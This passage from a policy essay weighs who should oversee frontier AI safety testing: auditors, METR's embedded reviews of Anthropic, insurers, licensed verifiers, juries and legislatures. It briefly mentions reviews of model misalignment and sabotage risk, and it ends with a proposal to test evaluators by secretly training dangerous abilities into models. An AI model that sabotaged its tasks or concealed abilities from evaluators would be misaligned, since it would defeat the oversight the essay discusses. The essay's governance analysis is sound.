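ARIA doesn't test models, and neither letter accuses Clifford of misusing information. The case still matters for testing institutes because they recruit from the same small group of people. A tester who hopes to work for a developer soon has a reason to avoid annoying it, and recusal rules can't do much about that.

### Auditors with access

Private auditors might combine the developers' knowledge with more independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving auditors deep access to non-public information so that they can check companies' safety claims and publish conclusions. The paper argues that publishing everything isn't realistic, because some details should stay secret and others need an expert to interpret them. It also argues against relying entirely on governments to have enough expertise and adapt quickly enough.

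Their proposal sorts audits into four levels by how much confidence people should have in the result. The lowest level matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. The second level is their near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more, take less on trust, and examine the whole company as well as its models. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

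Auditors have a conflict of interest when the company they inspect pays them. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000, and about $27 million more for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with standards that the government approves and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They would also require auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving to or from industry, and use standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor.

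These are serious protections, but the auditors would still need standards to audit against. Brundage and colleagues list the company's own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practices. Where there is little regulation, most of these standards come from the industry, so even a rigorous audit might show only that a company does what its competitors do.

### What METR could publish about Anthropic

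METR's work with Anthropic is the most detailed test so far of whether outside evaluators can be independent. METR does well on financial independence. It is funded by donations, has taken no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from frontier companies' employees, though it does use a large amount of free access to the companies' models.

METR has also published findings unfavorable to Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small and poorly framed survey of how people used its models. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

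Anthropic's control over what METR publishes has varied. The terms for Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) let Anthropic block the whole review. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. Six METR researchers now work with company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gave up its veto under the new publication terms, according to Dmytro Sizov's report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

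| METR's work | Anthropic's rights over the text | Effect on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, published 20 October | Veto publication; redact any part | No redactions; minor changes after Anthropic's comments |
| Research-speed assessment, published 5 November | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Embedded team, announced 15 October | No veto; redact only in narrow categories set in advance | METR may say publicly whether a redaction was justified |

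The written terms of a review are a poor guide to how much readers will learn from it. Anthropic removed nothing when it could block the whole review, but removed a great deal when it could only redact. How much readers learn depends a lot on how sensitive the subject is.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR saw for the research-speed assessment. From August to the end of October, Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with staff, though it could turn down individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to use the unreleased models. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before late 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them.

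METR's access to the private version of Anthropic's report let it find a problem that outsiders could not have found. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it added that a speed-up of more than two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement could be true and still give readers the wrong impression.

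METR was allowed to explain when a conclusion depended on redacted evidence, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. But it admitted, in words that Brinsa quotes, that readers still had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic explained that the missing details could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, since Anthropic wants the industry to slow down, but withholding the details could also protect it from competitors.

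Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

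Byrne has the better argument. If a parliamentary committee can't read the report, six METR researchers can know more about a risk to the public than any elected representative. The committee doesn't compete with Anthropic, and the report can be kept out of the newspapers without being withheld from the committee. Anthropic could fairly worry about leaks, but it could address that by letting a few members read the report in a secure room.

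In September, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Competitors could then copy what works, outside scientists could join the argument about standards, and everyone could see which evaluators were too friendly to the companies. Six weeks later, METR had to publish an assessment without most of its best evidence.

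Cotra also disagrees that auditing is the most urgent need. Auditors check claims, but companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to check, and there are no settled ways to measure the danger. Cotra therefore thinks evaluators should first investigate and produce evidence. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures, so the two approaches can overlap. But if Cotra is right about the lack of settled measures, people could easily take a certificate that a company "passed" to mean that the danger is better understood than it is.

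METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotage. METR acknowledged afterwards that its practices would not withstand a developer that was trying to game the review. It can publish a warning, but it can't order Anthropic to delay a model, and a company that disliked the warnings could stop inviting it. A legal right of access would help if companies stopped inviting METR, but METR would still have no authority from the people at risk, which it has never claimed to have.

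### Insurers

Insurers have an unusual kind of independence because they lose their own money if they misjudge a risk. They could inspect a developer and, if its testing is weak, charge it more or refuse to cover it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when this reduces harm overall. Insurance can also increase harm through moral hazard, because a company that doesn't have to pay for its accidents has less reason to prevent them.

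In a hypothetical case, a release has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $50 billion of harm, and the developer could pay at most $5 billion. A $10 million test would halve that chance, saving the public $25 million on average. The developer skips the test because bankruptcy protects it from liability beyond $5 billion, so the test would save it only $2.5 million on average.

If the law required full insurance, the insurer would expect to pay out $50 million per release without the test and $25 million with it. It could offer the developer a discount of up to $25 million for running the test, which would make the test worth running. But this works only if the insurer can tell that the test halves the risk. If it can't, the premium is the same either way, so the developer still skips the test and no longer has even the $5 billion at stake.

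Trout thinks insurance is most useful for catastrophes that hurt people other than customers, where ordinary market pressure is weakest. But insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information. Trout concludes that governments would have to require insurance, but only for catastrophic risks. Ideally, one specialised insurer would cover the few major developers, so that it didn't have to compete by asking less of them. The rules would forbid developers from insuring themselves through companies they own. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company didn't fund the research.

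The ideal insurer would be a mutual, which is owned by the companies it covers. Each developer would share the cost of its rivals' disasters, so it would want them to test properly. But the developers would also all want low premiums and cheap tests, and they might agree to both.

Insurers do worst at giving the public a voice. An insurer cares about harm that it may have to pay for. If nobody can prove which model helped a criminal, there is no claim, and the insurer has no reason to ask for a test that would have prevented the crime. Insurers base their idea of acceptable risk on what the courts make people pay for, so they can help enforce a standard but are poorly suited to setting one. They also have commercial reasons to keep their calculations private.

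### Verifiers with a licence

Fathom, an AI policy organisation, wants experts to set standards of care before anyone gets hurt. It objects to lawsuits mainly because judges and juries, who aren't experts, decide what was reasonable only after an injury. It argues that by the time a case reaches a courtroom, the field will have changed so much that companies will learn little from the verdict about what to do next.

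Fathom promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the government would license to check whether developers meet safety goals. IVOs would also keep their tests up to date. Developers who volunteered for verification and passed would receive some legal protection. An early version of California's Senate Bill 813, from 2025, would have given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over personal injury and property damage.

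The strongest arguments for licensed verifiers are competence and speed. A verifier could replace a test in weeks, and several could try different methods. If the government sets the goals and can revoke a licence, elected officials also keep some control over the amount of risk, which is an advantage over letting the Forum decide.

The weakness is the legal protection developers get in return. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the policy writer Dean Ball considers a similar bargain, in which companies or a standards body would set best practices and anyone who met them would have an effective safe harbour. A company with a better idea could ignore the practices and accept the ordinary risk of lawsuits. Ball worries, with some reason, that open-ended liability would stifle a useful technology.

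A reader objected in the comments that the hard cases are between a careless developer and an injured stranger who has no contract with it. The objection is persuasive, because the bargain gives the state better testing and the developer protection, but requires the stranger to give up a claim. Suppose a verifier certifies a model in January, and researchers show in March that the verifier's test misses half of all dangerous models. If the model injures somebody in April, the certificate could still defeat the lawsuit, even though the developer had a month to act on the research.

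Verifiers might also compete by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade their mortgage investments and could switch to another agency. Many investments with top grades turned out to be terrible. The government would need to check the verifiers' results and have enough experts of its own to do so.

Fathom acknowledges that plaintiffs need "their day in court". Taking that seriously means letting a certificate count as evidence of care, and letting the injured person show that the test was out of date or the verifier too friendly to the developer. Developers would get less certainty than they want, but a verifier whose tests worked would still be valuable to them, because accidents would be rarer and juries would have a reason to believe developers.

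### Juries and legislatures

A jury is more independent than any of the expert bodies, and its members have no careers in the AI industry to protect. They come from the public that is exposed to the risk, and the injured person can speak to them directly. They can also decide that an entire industry has been careless, which the industry is unlikely to decide about itself.

Jury trials are a clumsy way to make general rules. Jurors see one accident, usually hear nothing from the people who benefited from the model, and give a verdict without reasons. Another jury may reach the opposite verdict about the same safety test. Appeals courts publish reasons, but they mostly review cases for legal mistakes and can't commission a better evaluation.

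Legislatures have the best claim to decide how much risk everyone should accept. Voters can remove legislators, who can weigh injuries against benefits, demand information and amend a law that fails. But legislatures are slow, open to lobbying and short of technical knowledge, and so far they have mostly avoided the question. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to describe their thresholds but lets them choose the numbers.

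A legislature's claim to define acceptable safety testing is weaker than it looks, because AI models can harm people who have no vote in electing it. Californians elect the legislators who wrote SB 53, but a model released in California can injure someone in Kenya. No national legislature can represent everyone at risk, and an international body that tried would be even slower.

### Whether to wait for the public

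People who favour expert private bodies point out that models change within months. A statute that fixed the number of tries at ten could be obsolete before it took effect, and the EU has already postponed part of its AI Act partly because the standards weren't ready. Governments let private bodies write electrical codes and accounting rules, and most people are content with the results. Waiting for the public also leaves the decision to developers until a legislature acts.

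The opposing view is that knowing a lot about a risk doesn't entitle anyone to impose it. A surgeon understands an operation far better than the patient but still needs the patient's consent. Nobody can ask everyone a frontier model might hurt, so a vote by their representatives is the closest substitute. A maxim from Roman law holds that what affects everyone should have everyone's approval. On this view, if a private committee accepts a one in 1,000 chance of disaster, its speed in deciding doesn't justify imposing that risk on people who would have refused it.

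The two sides are often answering different questions. The argument from speed is about testing methods, which change every few months. A legislature has time to debate how many deaths would justify delaying a product, because views on that change much more slowly. The argument from consent is about how much risk to accept, and doesn't extend to technical questions such as how many tries a hacking challenge needs, where ordinary voters have no special insight.

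People could accept that division and still disagree. Airline regulators can ask for catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours because engineers have decades of data on how parts fail. If a legislature set a similar figure for AI, nobody could show that a model met it. Supporters of private bodies could reasonably say that the experts would then still decide everything, while claiming to follow the law.

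A legislature could set a measurable standard for how well testers detect dangers and leave the methods to them. For example, it could require a trial in which one team secretly trains a dangerous ability into some models and another team has to find it. Lawmakers might require the testers to find the ability in 95 out of 100 such models. If the testers found it in only 70, lawmakers would have to choose openly between accepting more risk and delaying releases. Private experts could run these trials before any law exists, as long as passing them didn't take away an injured person's right to sue. The trials would cover only dangers that somebody had thought to plant, so a good score would be weak evidence about abilities that nobody expected.
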